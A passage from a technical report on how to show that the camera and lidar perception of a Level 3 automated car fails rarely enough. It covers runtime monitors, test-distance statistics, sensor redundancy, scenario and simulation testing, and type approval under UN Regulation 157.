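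Proofs for cars and aircraft that steer by camera usually replace the perception network with something simpler. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) lists several such studies, mostly on runway landing and lane tracking, that use an approximate model of perception, a simplified network, or a special model of how the image forms. The proof applies to the real vehicle only to the extent that the replacement behaves like the original network.

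A recent alternative is to measure the perception error and apply the proof only to the rest of the system. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) divides the car's possible states into regions and uses data to find, for each region, a limit that the error will stay below with a chosen probability. It then calculates everywhere the car could go if the error stays within those limits. It demonstrates the method on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley and on another model racing car with lidar.

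This is probably the more promising approach for a Level 3 car, because it doesn't require anyone to describe a pallet in pixels. A proof could establish that the car stops in time if the perception system reports the pallet while it is still at least 150 metres away. How often the system fails to do so would still have to be measured.

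## Can the car recognise when its perception is unreliable?

If a Level 3 car could detect when its perception was failing, it could slow down or ask the driver to take over. Developers try to detect these failures with runtime monitors, programs that run alongside a network and warn when its output may be wrong. Monitors can detect some problems well, such as a defective camera or a scene much darker than the training images. On recorded driving data, though, published monitors either miss many of the network's errors or warn so often that a car could not act on every warning.

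### What a monitor can check

The simplest monitor uses the network's own confidence. Many classifiers end with softmax, a step that converts raw scores into numbers that add up to one. Raw scores of 4 for "clear road" and 1 for "obstacle" become 95% and 5%, and the monitor warns if the higher figure is below a threshold. But softmax only rescales the scores. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), reports that it often gives wrong answers high confidence. An object detector that misses a pallet may also output nothing at that spot, leaving no score to check.

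The car can estimate uncertainty by running several variants of a network on the same image. Monte Carlo dropout, a common method, switches off a random selection of the network's units on each run. If ten runs all place a stopped car at about 80 metres, the result looks stable, but if four find no car, the monitor issues a warning. Ten runs take roughly ten times the computation of one, and variants that learned from the same images can all make the same mistake.

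Out-of-distribution detection compares the input with the training data. One version uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary road scenes tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy triggers a warning. Other versions measure how far the values in a late layer of the perception network are from those the training images produced.

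Checks over time rely on the fact that solid objects don't vanish. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that tracks objects from frame to frame and caught 29 of 31 failures. In one of them, a nearby pedestrian disappeared from the network's output without having left the area. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios, which at 95% confidence allows a rate of up to 3.6% per scenario. If each scenario stood for a minute of driving, that would mean up to about two false alarms an hour. This kind of check can't catch a pallet that the network never detects.

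A monitor can also check whether sensors disagree. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain et al., 2024) describes a monitor that compares the object lists from a camera network and a lidar network within a zone around the car that depends on its speed and steering. It warns if the lists differ by more than a set amount. The researchers tested it on a model car in a laboratory and assessed it only qualitatively. The monitor gives no warning if both networks miss the same object, and a mismatch alone doesn't show which sensor is right.

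### Activation patterns in a layer of four neurons

The toolkit that Cheng and colleagues used on Audi's Level 3 component includes a different kind of monitor, which checks the network's internal activity. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) explains how it works.

For each image, a ReLU unit is either off (written 0) or on (written 1). Suppose a late layer has four units, and an image produces the values 0.8, 1.3, 0 and 0.2. Its activation pattern is 1101. After training, the developers run the training images through the network again and record the pattern of each correctly classified image, keeping a separate set for each class. Suppose the images of clear road produced four patterns: 1100, 1101, 1110 and 1111.

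The monitor stores them in a binary decision diagram, a chain of yes/no questions about the units. In all four patterns the first two units are on, and the other two can be on or off, so two questions are enough. If either of the first two units is off, the pattern is new. Otherwise it is in the collection. A real layer can produce a huge number of patterns, but a lookup never needs more than one question per unit. Such diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 units, so in larger layers the developers monitor only the units that most influence the output.

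Now the network classifies a wet pallet as clear road, with the pattern 0010. The nearest stored pattern, 1110, differs in two positions, so the Hamming distance is two. The developers choose the largest distance the monitor accepts without a warning. If they choose zero or one, the monitor warns about the pallet. If they choose two, it never warns about anything, because all 16 possible patterns are within two steps of a stored one. If the pallet had produced 1101, which is a stored pattern, the monitor would not have warned at any setting, even though "clear road" is wrong.

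The monitor warns only when no correctly classified training image of that class produced a pattern within the chosen distance. Cheng and colleagues argue that this guarantee makes the monitor easier to certify than one based on statistics. The absence of a warning carries no comparable guarantee.

They tested the method on handwritten digits, monitoring a layer of 40 units. The network misclassified 1.19% of the images. Converted into counts for 10,000 test images, the published percentages are:

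| Tolerated distance | Warnings | Errors with a warning | Errors without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 |

Cheng and colleagues highlight the last row, where the monitor gives no warning for 99.4% of images and nearly a third of its warnings correspond to a real error. The last column matters more for driving. At that setting, the monitor gave no warning for 100 of the 119 errors.

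A second monitor, for stop signs, flagged about 33% of images at distance zero and 4.6% at distance three, where just over half of the warnings were errors. These percentages are weak evidence because they fit a sample of only 240 images, which would mean six errors in 11 warnings. The researchers also tried the method on a network that picks out the car in front for automated motorway driving, but published no figures for it.

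### From one frame to an hour of driving

A monitor for a car's perception has to miss few failures, raise few false alarms and warn quickly. Improving one of these usually makes another worse.

Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, tested activation monitoring on a laboratory race track, with a network that computes waypoints from camera images. Even tiny changes in daylight could set off false alarms. The best monitor of the original kind raised false alarms on 0.62% of images from normal driving. Cheng then changed what the monitor stores. For each training image, a program calculates how far each unit's value could move if the input changed slightly, and if a unit could end up either on or off, the monitor accepts both. False alarms fell to 0.125%. The monitor still responded to darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as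 often as before, although Cheng doesn't report how often that was.

At ten frames a second, a camera produces 36,000 frames an hour. A false-alarm rate of 1%, which Cheng calls unacceptable for automated driving, would mean 360 false alarms an hour. At 0.62% there would be 223, and at 0.125% there would still be 45, or one every 80 seconds. If each one led to a transition demand, the driver would have little time to read between demands.

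The obvious remedy is to wait for several warnings in a row. If false alarms are independent and occur in 0.125% of frames, the expected number of runs of three is

36,000 × 0.00125³ ≈ 0.00007 per hour

or about one in 14,000 hours. The wait seems short, since the third frame comes only 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 130 km/h covers seven metres in that time. But a monitor doesn't respond to every frame of a real failure. If it responds to 70% of them, it takes 6.4 frames on average to get three warnings in a row. By then the car has travelled about 20 metres and used up the half second it has to start braking under Regulation 157's minimum detection range.

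False alarms are also unlikely to be independent, because an odd shadow stays in view for many frames. If each false alarm lasts a second, the 45 false frames an hour form four or five episodes, all of which pass the three-frame filter. To suppress them, the filter would have to wait for an eleventh frame, and the car would travel 36 metres in that time.

### Results on driving data

Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested a monitor for a lidar detector on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, mostly in cities. The monitor has to flag every frame in which the detector misses at least one road user in a corridor 11 metres wide and 50 metres long ahead of the car. The detector missed at least one there in 918 of the 6,019 test frames. The monitor summarises the values in two of the detector's layers over four frames, and a small network trained on known misses turns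 these summaries into a warning score.

Developers can set the warning threshold to catch more misses, at the price of more false alarms:

| Misses caught | Share of good frames with a false alarm | False alarms among 5,101 good frames |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | about 1,220 |
| 80% | 50.2% | about 2,560 |
| 90% | 64.2% | about 3,270 |
| 95% | 75.9% | about 3,870 |

No car could hand over control or brake based on such warnings. Yatbaz and colleagues accept this and propose the monitor as one signal among several. The test is stricter than driving requires, because many of the misses would have been harmless, for example if they lasted a single frame. But the corridor covers only a third of the range a car needs at 130 km/h, and the study did not measure how soon a warning follows the start of a failure.

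The detector's own confidence score was worse than chance at identifying frames with missed objects. Given one frame with a miss and one without, it ranked the frame with the miss as more suspect 44% of the time, compared with 70% for the new monitor. This is probably because misses are more common in crowded scenes, where at least one object usually gets a high score.

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, predicted a camera detector's misses from the weather, the type of road, the time of day and measures of image quality such as contrast. Of the five monitors they compared, two were no better than a third that issued warnings at random. A neural network monitor caught about 85% of the misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car, but it gave needless warnings on 77% of images. The researchers' own monitor, built from readable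 rules, gave needless warnings on only 3%, but it caught none of the dangerous misses. They attribute this to having already excluded the conditions that the detector handles badly, which left little to improve. Yet about one image in 200 still contained a dangerous miss, so their conclusion that the monitor can make the car safer is hard to accept for this hazard.

The overall quality of an image is a poor guide to whether perception is reliable, because the effect of glare depends on where it falls. *Hidden Hazards* (2026) tested driving models that plan a path from camera images in 688 scenes. With clear images, 16.1% of the planned paths led to a collision. Glare over the hazard raised this to 19.9%, but with the same glare elsewhere in the image, the rate was 15.7%. When stronger glare covered the hazard, the planned paths went about 5% further in five seconds than with clear images,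 so the models did not slow down when the hazard was obscured. A monitor that measures only the total amount of glare could not distinguish the dangerous images from the harmless ones.

*SemanticSpray++* (2024) provides suitable recordings of spray, with labelled camera, lidar and radar data from a car following another vehicle along a wet airstrip. They include moments when spray, a wiper or reflected sunlight hides the vehicle ahead. But *DRIVE-C* (2026) points out that the most widely used driving datasets, including nuScenes, offer no systematic control over the type and severity of such disturbances. No public study appears to report a monitor's missed failures, false alarms and delay in real motorway spray or at real motorway roadworks. The nearest equivalent for roadworks is the construction site on Cheng's laboratory track.

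### Finding lost loads pixel by pixel

Researchers have studied lost loads more than spray or roadworks. Several public benchmarks test how well a program can mark every pixel that belongs to an unfamiliar object. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) distinguishes benchmarks with small obstacles, such as boxes and debris on the road, from those with animals and unusual vehicles.

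The best method listed in *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) finds 95% of the pixels belonging to unfamiliar objects in RoadAnomaly, a set of 60 images, and wrongly marks 2.1% of the other pixels. The paper's own method, which needs no extra training, wrongly marks 62%. In a two-megapixel image, 2.1% is about 42,000 pixels, far more than a pallet covers at 100 metres. A car would have to group the marked pixels into objects and discard most of them, and these scores don't show how many false obstacles would remain per hour.

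Searching only the road surface helps detect unfamiliar objects. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) does this and reports strong results on two road-obstacle datasets, but weaker results on RoadAnomaly, which also includes strange objects on pavements and in the sky. This is a sensible trade-off for a motorway car.

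Comparing 2.1% here with 75.9% on nuScenes exaggerates the difference between benchmarks and driving, because one figure is measured over pixels and the other over frames. It is also easier to spot a cow on the road than to predict that a detector will miss an ordinary, half-hidden cyclist. Still, Ferreira and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which several monitors did poorly despite good results in their original papers, so a carmaker would need to reproduce any benchmark result on its own network and roads.

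### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Many monitors detect unfamiliar inputs, but the car needs to detect wrong outputs. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the two can differ. An image classifier that was right on 93.7% of ordinary test images was still right on 80.4% after they were noticeably brightened. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would therefore reject about four correct answers for every wrong one. The network also misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had been trained on, even though these were familiar inputs.

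The researchers then simulated a perfect novelty detector, which flags every unfamiliar image and no others. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, it typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors occurred on familiar images.

The share of errors that a novelty detector misses could be much larger on a road, where most images are familiar. Suppose a network is wrong on 6% of familiar images and on every image of a new kind of object. If familiar and new images are equally common, a perfect novelty detector misses about 6% of the errors. If only one image in 1,000 shows a new kind of object, the detector misses about 98% of them.

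Real detectors can also miss unfamiliar objects. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. A standard method based on the network's internal values was barely better than chance at recognising the dogs as unfamiliar (0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The network had never needed to learn what separates a dog from a cat, so the two produced similar values. Activation patterns have the same weakness, because a pallet's pattern may match a stored one if nothing in training required the network to separate a pallet from a shadow. Li and colleagues argue that larger networks, more data and combining several networks don't remove the problem.

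Novelty detection is still useful for the narrower purpose of warning that the car may have left conditions like those the developers examined. The error rates in a safety case apply only in such conditions, as does any proof that assumes familiar neuron values, so a warning is a good reason for caution even if the network is right.

Yatbaz and colleagues trained a monitor on the network's actual errors, which avoids confusing unfamiliar inputs with errors. But this approach requires many labelled errors, and these are unlikely to include the rarest and most surprising ones.

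### What the car can do with a warning

The mildest response is to slow down, leave a larger gap and postpone any lane change. Suppose the car is travelling at 130 km/h when a monitor flags the camera as unreliable, and the lidar can still detect obstacles at 90 metres. Under Regulation 157's minimum detection ranges, the car may then travel at no more than 100 km/h. Braking gently at 2 m/s², it needs 4.2 seconds and 133 metres to slow to that speed, and until then it is driving too fast for its detection range.

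Another response is to stop using the suspect network. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) proposes running several perception networks in parallel and excluding any that disagrees too much with the rest. If a second monitor finds an unfamiliar object, the car switches to a simpler program without learned components. This program groups lidar points into clusters and identifies them by fixed size rules, using rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. If the problem persists, the car makes a minimum risk manoeuvre. The researchers ran both monitors on a test vehicle but did not validate the switch to the simpler program. That program might miss the object that triggered the switch if it fits neither shape, as with a flat pallet.

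A transition demand suits only slow changes such as thickening fog. Ferreira and colleagues warn that handing over control can be dangerous when a fast reaction is needed, and that emergency braking may not be safe on a motorway.

If the network has missed a stopped lorry 150 metres ahead, the car must start braking at 8 m/s² within 1.9 seconds to stop in time. A warning within that time helps only if the car brakes hard in response, and most monitors indicate that something may be wrong but not where. A disagreement between lidar and camera is more useful because the lidar also gives the position of the suspected obstacle.

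The car's response to an alarm has to suit the monitor's false-alarm rate. At 45 false alarms an hour, easing off the accelerator each time would be irritating, but braking hard would endanger the traffic behind.

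## How much testing would show that perception fails rarely enough?

It would take billions of kilometres of driving to show that a Level 3 car causes no more deaths than ordinary motorway traffic. Developers therefore split the problem into smaller claims about particular hazards and sensors, and test those claims on tracks, on recorded data and in simulation. This needs far less driving, but it adds assumptions that are themselves hard to test.

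### Three divided by the rate

Suppose a car has r fatal crashes per kilometre on average. Its chance of driving n kilometres without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the test must be so long that a car with rate r would have at most a 5% chance of completing it without a fatal crash:

e^(−rn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

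In the early 2010s, German motorways had about one fatal crash per 662 million kilometres, so the rule of three gives a test distance of roughly two billion kilometres. The present rate, between one and two deaths per billion vehicle-kilometres, gives 1.5 to 3 billion. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 100 km/h would need about 23 years to cover two billion kilometres.

A car exactly as safe as the average would have only a 5% chance of passing this test. The developer can allow a few fatal crashes in a longer test, which gives a good car a better chance:

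| Fatal crashes allowed | Distance needed | How much safer than average the car must be for a 50% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 billion km | 4.3 times |
| 1 | 3.1 billion km | 2.8 times |
| 5 | 7.0 billion km | 1.9 times |

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, made similar calculations for fully autonomous cars on all American roads. They used rates per 100 million miles of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes. The distances are in miles:

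| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no events during the test | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

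The 275 million miles are about 443 million kilometres, less than a quarter of the German figure. Both figures come from the same formula, but American roads as a whole have over four times as many deaths per kilometre as German motorways have fatal crashes. It takes more test driving to show that a car is no worse than human drivers on a safer road.

The level of confidence is a choice, and Kalra and Paddock mention that the car industry sometimes uses 50% for components. At that level, 460 million kilometres on German motorways without a fatal crash would be enough, but a car whose fatal crash rate was just over the limit would pass almost half the time.

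CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) applies this reasoning to Waymo and argues that the company's 96 million miles with passengers are far too few to judge the risk of death. At the human rate of about one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have a 38% chance of driving 96 million miles without a death. Even a record with no deaths would only rule out rates above about three times the human rate.

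### Is the calculation too pessimistic?

Driverless Future, a commentator's website, calls the RAND argument untenable and says it contains major oversights. The RAND calculation treats accidents as independent events with a constant rate. This is doubtful for cars that share software, but dropping the assumption usually means that more testing is needed. If failures came in groups of five, as when five Waymo cars entered construction zones on one day, a test would need about five times the distance to establish the same average rate.

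The choice of benchmark is a more serious difficulty. Kalra and Paddock point out that the American death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a car that matched human drivers at the start of a long test might not match them at the end. Another obstacle, according to Jäger, Krolo and Jäger's *Approach for a Reliability Proof of Autonomous Vehicles Compared to Human Drivers* (2025), is the lack of data on people driving under comparable conditions. Their case study compares driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers there. A fair comparison for Drive Pilot would need the crash rate of people driving in the right-hand lane, behind another vehicle, at no more than 95 km/h. An overall motorway rate also includes drunk drivers, motorcyclists and cars travelling at 200 km/h, so it sets too easy a target.

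Test driving is still useful for easier questions. About 200 million kilometres without a fatal crash would show that a car is less than ten times as dangerous as average motorway traffic. Much shorter tests can measure injury and crash rates, but those rates are a poor guide to deaths if the software handles ordinary traffic well and fails mainly with rare objects at high speed.

### A new network has not driven those kilometres

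Retraining a perception network changes its weights, and the kilometres already driven are evidence about the old weights. Salay and colleagues expect developers to retrain these networks often, because they find useful new training examples or because conditions on the road change.

If 100,000 customers each drove 1,000 kilometres a month at Level 3, the fleet would take 20 months to cover two billion kilometres. The carmaker would probably have replaced the network at least once by then.

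The old evidence still has some value, because the new network will usually give the same answers. But the few answers that differ can greatly increase the rate of dangerous misses. Suppose the old network dangerously missed one hazard in ten million, and the new one responds differently to one in 10,000. If half of those different responses are dangerous misses, the new network misses one hazard in 20,000, which is 500 times as many as before, even though the two networks agree on 99.99% of hazards.

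Developers can run the new network on stored sensor data and examine every scene where the output has changed. This works well for finding new errors in familiar situations. It becomes less reliable if they keep retraining until the network passes the same recordings, because the network may then perform better on those recordings than on the road. Recordings that the training team has never seen avoid this problem, but there must be enough of them to reveal rare errors, and developers can use them only a few times.

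Some of the safety argument still applies after the network is retrained. Salay and colleagues suggest taking the frequency of rain from weather services and the mix of vehicle colours and shapes from sales statistics. Retraining doesn't change these figures, though the frequency of a hazard can change if the car's driving rules take the network's weaknesses into account, for example by avoiding busy roads.

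### How many obstacles may the car miss?

Most missed detections are harmless, so a developer can start from a limit on fatal crashes and calculate a permitted rate of dangerous perception errors, as in BMW's example.

Suppose the limit for the whole car is 1.5 fatal crashes per billion kilometres, and the developer allocates a tenth of it to stationary obstacles that perception detects too late. Suppose also that the car meets such an obstacle once every 10,000 kilometres, that half of the late detections end in a crash because hard braking or a swerve prevents the rest, and that one crash in ten is fatal. All these figures are invented. If p is the probability of a late detection, then

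(1/10,000) × p × 0.5 × 0.1 ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per km, so p ≤ 3 × 10⁻⁵

The car must detect all but about one in 33,000 obstacles in time. By the rule of three, 100,000 encounters without a late detection would show with 95% confidence that it meets this limit.

Collecting those encounters on public roads would take a billion kilometres of driving. That is much less than the 20 billion needed to test directly for fatal crashes of this kind, but still too far to drive before a car goes on sale. Staging the encounters on a track would shorten the testing even more. At five minutes each, 100,000 runs would take one car about a year of continuous driving, so several cars could finish in a few months. The runs would have to reflect the mix of obstacles, weather and light on real motorways, because 100,000 runs at the same parked car would prove very little.

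The other numbers in the calculation need evidence too. If three crashes in ten are fatal, the permitted probability of a late detection falls to one in 100,000. To estimate how often an error leads to a crash, Salay and colleagues propose simulating random encounters, inserting perception errors and counting the collisions. Simulation suits this task because the result depends mainly on speeds, distances and brakes and does not require realistic camera images.

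Salay and colleagues suggest reserving 0.6% of the limit for unlisted hazards, because an American list of typical pre-crash situations leaves out 0.6% of reported crashes of cars and other light vehicles. They acknowledge that this assumes automated cars crash in the same situations as people. That would be a poor assumption for a learned component, since human crash data contain few cases like Waymo's cars driving between the cones of a closed lane. Even for ordinary crashes, if automation prevented 90% of the listed ones and none of the others, the unlisted share would grow from 0.6% to about 6%.

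### Two sensors and a shared cause

Redundancy promises to make a very low miss rate affordable. If a camera and a lidar each miss one hazard in 10,000 independently, both miss the same one in

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

A developer would need 300 million encounters without a joint miss to demonstrate that figure directly for the pair, but could demonstrate each sensor's rate separately with only 30,000 encounters.

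Now suppose that 1% of the misses have a cause that affects both sensors. The shared causes alone make both miss

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in a million

so the pair is about 100 times worse than the independent calculation predicts. In statistical terms, a correlation of only 0.01 between the two sensors' errors is enough to do this.

Such a small correlation is very hard to rule out. If the camera misses 300 hazards and the lidar detects every one of them, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the lidar shares no more than 1% of the camera's misses. But if the camera misses one hazard in 10,000, collecting 300 misses takes about three million encounters, as many as testing the pair directly for a joint miss rate of one in a million. Redundancy still makes the car safer, but it reduces the testing only if the developer has some other reason to believe that the sensors fail independently.

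Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, tested this belief on networks that recognise handwritten digits rendered as three-dimensional shapes. They found that networks doing the same task made correlated errors in at least some cases. To imitate different sensors, they gave the networks up to five flat views of each shape from different directions. This reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to save as much test data as independent networks would.

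Recognising digits is very different from perceiving a motorway, and five views of one shape differ less from each other than a camera image does from a lidar scan. A real pair of sensors may do better because they work on different physical principles, or worse because spray affects both and a flat pallet is hard for either to detect. No carmaker appears to have published the correlation between its sensors' errors on the road.

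A developer can test known shared causes one at a time, in line with Werling and colleagues' proposal. Suppose that, in heavy spray, each sensor misses one obstacle in 50. If the sensors failed independently, both would miss the same obstacle one time in 2,500. If track tests show that this happens one time in 200, and one obstacle in 5,000 appears in heavy spray, spray alone causes one joint miss per million obstacles. Five thousand runs in artificial spray would produce about 25 joint misses, enough for a rough estimate, and would be much more practical than three million ordinary encounters.

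Redundancy can also increase false braking. To benefit fully from two sensors, the car has to brake when either one reports an obstacle, which roughly doubles false braking if both raise false alarms equally often. BMW's example design compromises by braking when two of three channels agree. It would ignore most false alarms from a single channel, and if each channel independently missed one hazard in 10,000, it would miss about three in 100 million.

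### Testing scenarios instead of kilometres

Most kilometres on a motorway contain nothing difficult. Scenario-based testing leaves them out and concentrates on situations that might cause trouble. The German research project PEGASUS, which ran from 2016 to 2019 and involved carmakers, suppliers and research institutes, developed such a method for Level 3 motorway driving. Its successor, VVM, worked on Levels 4 and 5.

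Engineers begin with a description such as "a vehicle cuts in", set a range for each relevant quantity, such as the two vehicles' speeds, the gap and the sideways speed, then choose exact values and run the test. If five quantities can each take ten values, there are 100,000 versions of one cut-in. Adding three kinds of weather, three kinds of light and ten types of vehicle raises the total to nine million. Simulation can cover a large share of these, but a test track can cover only a small sample, chosen by risk or by a rule such as pair coverage.

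The method suits planning well but leaves important questions about perception open. In *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021) divide the problem of testing perception into scenarios, criteria for a good result and reference data that show what was really there. They conclude that none of the three parts appeared to be sufficiently solved. Their review focuses on other road users and largely leaves out static obstacles, so a solution within its scope might still not cover the pallet.

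Developers often choose test scenarios by searching recordings for near misses and hard braking. This finds situations that are difficult for a driver, but those are not always difficult for a network, and it can miss others that are. For example, a stopped car 200 metres ahead in clear weather is not an emergency, so it would not appear in a list of near misses. It becomes an emergency if low sun hides the car from the camera until it is 60 metres away.

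### Are the scenarios complete?

No test can prove that a list of scenarios is complete, but recordings can show how incomplete it probably is. A standard statistical estimate uses the number of kinds of situation that have occurred exactly once. If there are 200 of these in a million kilometres of recordings, further driving should reveal a new kind about every 5,000 kilometres.

If only one in 1,000 of these new situations led to a fatal crash, there would still be one death every five million kilometres, more than 130 times the rate on German motorways in the early 2010s. The developer would have to show either that new kinds of situation are much rarer or that the car handles nearly all of them safely without having been tested on them.

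The estimate depends on how finely engineers sort the recordings. If "object on the road" is a single category, a pallet and a mattress count as the same situation, and the list of situations soon looks complete. If every object has its own category, new categories keep appearing. The right categories would group objects that the network treats alike, but nobody knows in advance which objects those are.

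Distance-based testing has the same gap, since a car that has never encountered a mattress on the road has not been tested on one either. With a scenario catalogue, engineers can at least see what has been left out, and after the first encounter with a mattress they can create hundreds of variations instead of waiting for the next one.

### Who knows what was really there?

To count misses, engineers need a more reliable record of the scene than the one the car produced. On a test track they have one because they placed the obstacle themselves, and in simulation the program stores the position of every object. On public roads, they can have people label the recordings, record the same scene with a second set of better sensors, or use software that identifies a distant object in later frames, once it is closer, and traces it back to earlier ones.

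These references also contain errors. Suppose a recording shows a million objects, and the labellers overlook 1,000 of them. The network misses ten of the labelled objects, so its miss rate appears to be one in 100,000. If it also misses 1% of the overlooked objects, those ten misses go uncounted, and the true rate is twice as high. It could easily miss more than 1% of them, because a dark object against a dark road is difficult for both people and networks to see.

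Working backwards from later frames reduces this problem for stationary obstacles in the car's own lane, which usually become easy to see as the car gets closer. It helps less with a pallet that the car passes at a distance or an object that leaves the road before the car arrives.

### Does a simulated pallet fool the network like a real one?

Simulation can give the planning software a list of objects, with errors added on purpose, and calculate whether the car crashes. It can also generate artificial camera, radar and lidar data for the perception networks to process. Hoss and colleagues expect simulation to greatly reduce real-world testing of the parts of the car that consist mainly of software. They still consider real tests pivotal for perception, because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to reproduce.

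Simulated sensor data can look convincing and still be a poor test. Suppose a network misses 2% of objects in real recordings and 2% in a simulated copy of the same scenes. If the misses occur in completely different frames, the simulation does not show which situations are dangerous on the road, even though the rates match. The rates might also differ once engineers simulate a scene they have not recorded.

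A better check is to rebuild recorded scenes in the simulator and compare the network's errors frame by frame. If the network missed an object in 100 recorded frames and also misses it in 90 of the simulated versions, with few additional misses elsewhere, the simulator reproduces those errors well. Engineers should repeat this for every kind of condition they simulate, since a good result in sunshine doesn't show that the simulated spray is realistic.

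Replaying real recordings avoids artificial images and is practical to repeat for every new version of a network. But if the new software would have braked earlier or moved to the left, the next image still shows the view from the old position. Replay is therefore well suited to counting missed objects but poorly suited to finding out what the car would have done about them. Replacing or moving a camera can also make years of recordings much less useful.

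### Making rare events common

Importance sampling lets a simulation produce dangerous events much more often than they occur in traffic. It corrects for the difference by giving each result a weight equal to its real frequency divided by its frequency in the simulation.

Suppose one cut-in in 10,000 leaves a gap of less than ten metres, and engineers make half of the simulated cut-ins this short. Each of these then counts with a weight of

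(1/10,000) / (1/2) = 0.0002

If 10,000 simulated cut-ins lead to 50 crashes, all after short gaps, the estimated crash probability is 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in a million cut-ins. With ordinary sampling, the engineers would have to simulate about 50 million cut-ins to see as many crashes. The method works well for risks that depend on speeds and gaps.

Oversampling dangerous events in simulation depends on knowing what makes them dangerous. If the network fails on grey trailers in wet weather and the simulation has no setting for trailer colour, sampling more short gaps will not find the failure. The estimated risk may then look precise but be far too low. It is just as important to know how often the sampled events occur on real roads. If short gaps occur in one cut-in in 2,000 rather than an assumed one in 10,000, the true risk is five times the estimate.

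### Letting customers' cars collect the evidence

Cars already on the road can supply those frequencies, as recordings from customers' cars did for BMW's test design. They can also run a new perception network in the background ("shadow mode") while the driver or an older system controls the car. The car stores a scene for the engineers when there is a mismatch, for example when the driver brakes hard but the network detects no obstacle.

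If 100,000 cars each drove 10,000 kilometres a year on motorways, they would cover a billion kilometres annually without exposing anyone to the untested software. A carmaker could collect this evidence at Level 2 before offering Level 3 if the cars had the same sensors, since cars without lidar could not test a network that uses lidar data.

Background testing counts only the misses that trigger a recording. If the driver also overlooks the pallet and the wheels pass on either side of it, the car records nothing. Also storing and carefully labelling a random sample of scenes would show roughly what the triggers fail to capture, but at a miss rate of one in 33,000 the sample would have to be very large. The network also never controls the car, so the data cannot show how its braking and steering would have changed the situation.

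A carmaker eventually has to let the system drive, and Kalra and Paddock expect uncertainty to remain even after the best alternative tests. They recommend pilot studies in which companies, insurers, governments and consumers would share the liability. Starting with a small fleet limits the harm if the safety estimate is wrong. If 1,000 cars each drive 10,000 kilometres at Level 3, and the system is ten times as dangerous as German motorway traffic was in the early 2010s, the expected number of fatal crashes is about 0.15. With 100,000 such cars, it is 15. Before expanding the fleet, the carmaker would have to check for missed obstacles, late braking and near misses.

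## On what evidence do authorities approve a Level 3 system?

Under UN Regulation 157, an authority judges a Level 3 system on the manufacturer's documents and an audit of the manufacturer's safety work, along with track tests and a few hours of driving on public roads. The authority's tests are far too short to reveal rare failures, so nearly all the evidence about them comes from the manufacturer. The regulation sets no requirements for training data.

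### The documents and the audit

The paperwork has three parts. A brief information document becomes part of the approval. A fuller package explains the system's functions, limits and safety concept, and the authority keeps it for at least ten years after production ends. The manufacturer keeps the most informative evidence, which is the confidential hazard analysis and the validation results, but has to let the authority inspect it, for example at the manufacturer's engineering offices.

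Annex 4 of the United Nations text sets out the audit. The manufacturer must show that its system will not increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The authority inspects the hazard analysis, the test plans and the criteria for a good result, but it only has to make "spot checks of selected hazards". For example, it might pick a stationary car in low sun and follow the argument from that hazard through the design to the test results.

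If a manufacturer has analysed 500 hazards, five of them badly, an assessor who checks 25 at random has about a 23% chance of finding at least one of the bad analyses. A good assessor doesn't choose at random and will dig further after one weak answer, so the actual chance depends heavily on who the assessor is.

The authority must also simulate a fault in at least one unit, such as a sensor, and check how the car reacts. The annex rules out testing several faults at once in this way, so the test can't show what happens if the camera and the lidar fail together.

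The audit also covers the company itself. The manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning working processes for safety from design to scrapping, and must extend most of it to its suppliers. It must also arrange regular independent audits of these processes.

Assessors need to know ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by faults, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a fault. They also need to understand the links with cybersecurity. The annex doesn't require any knowledge of machine learning.

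### On the track

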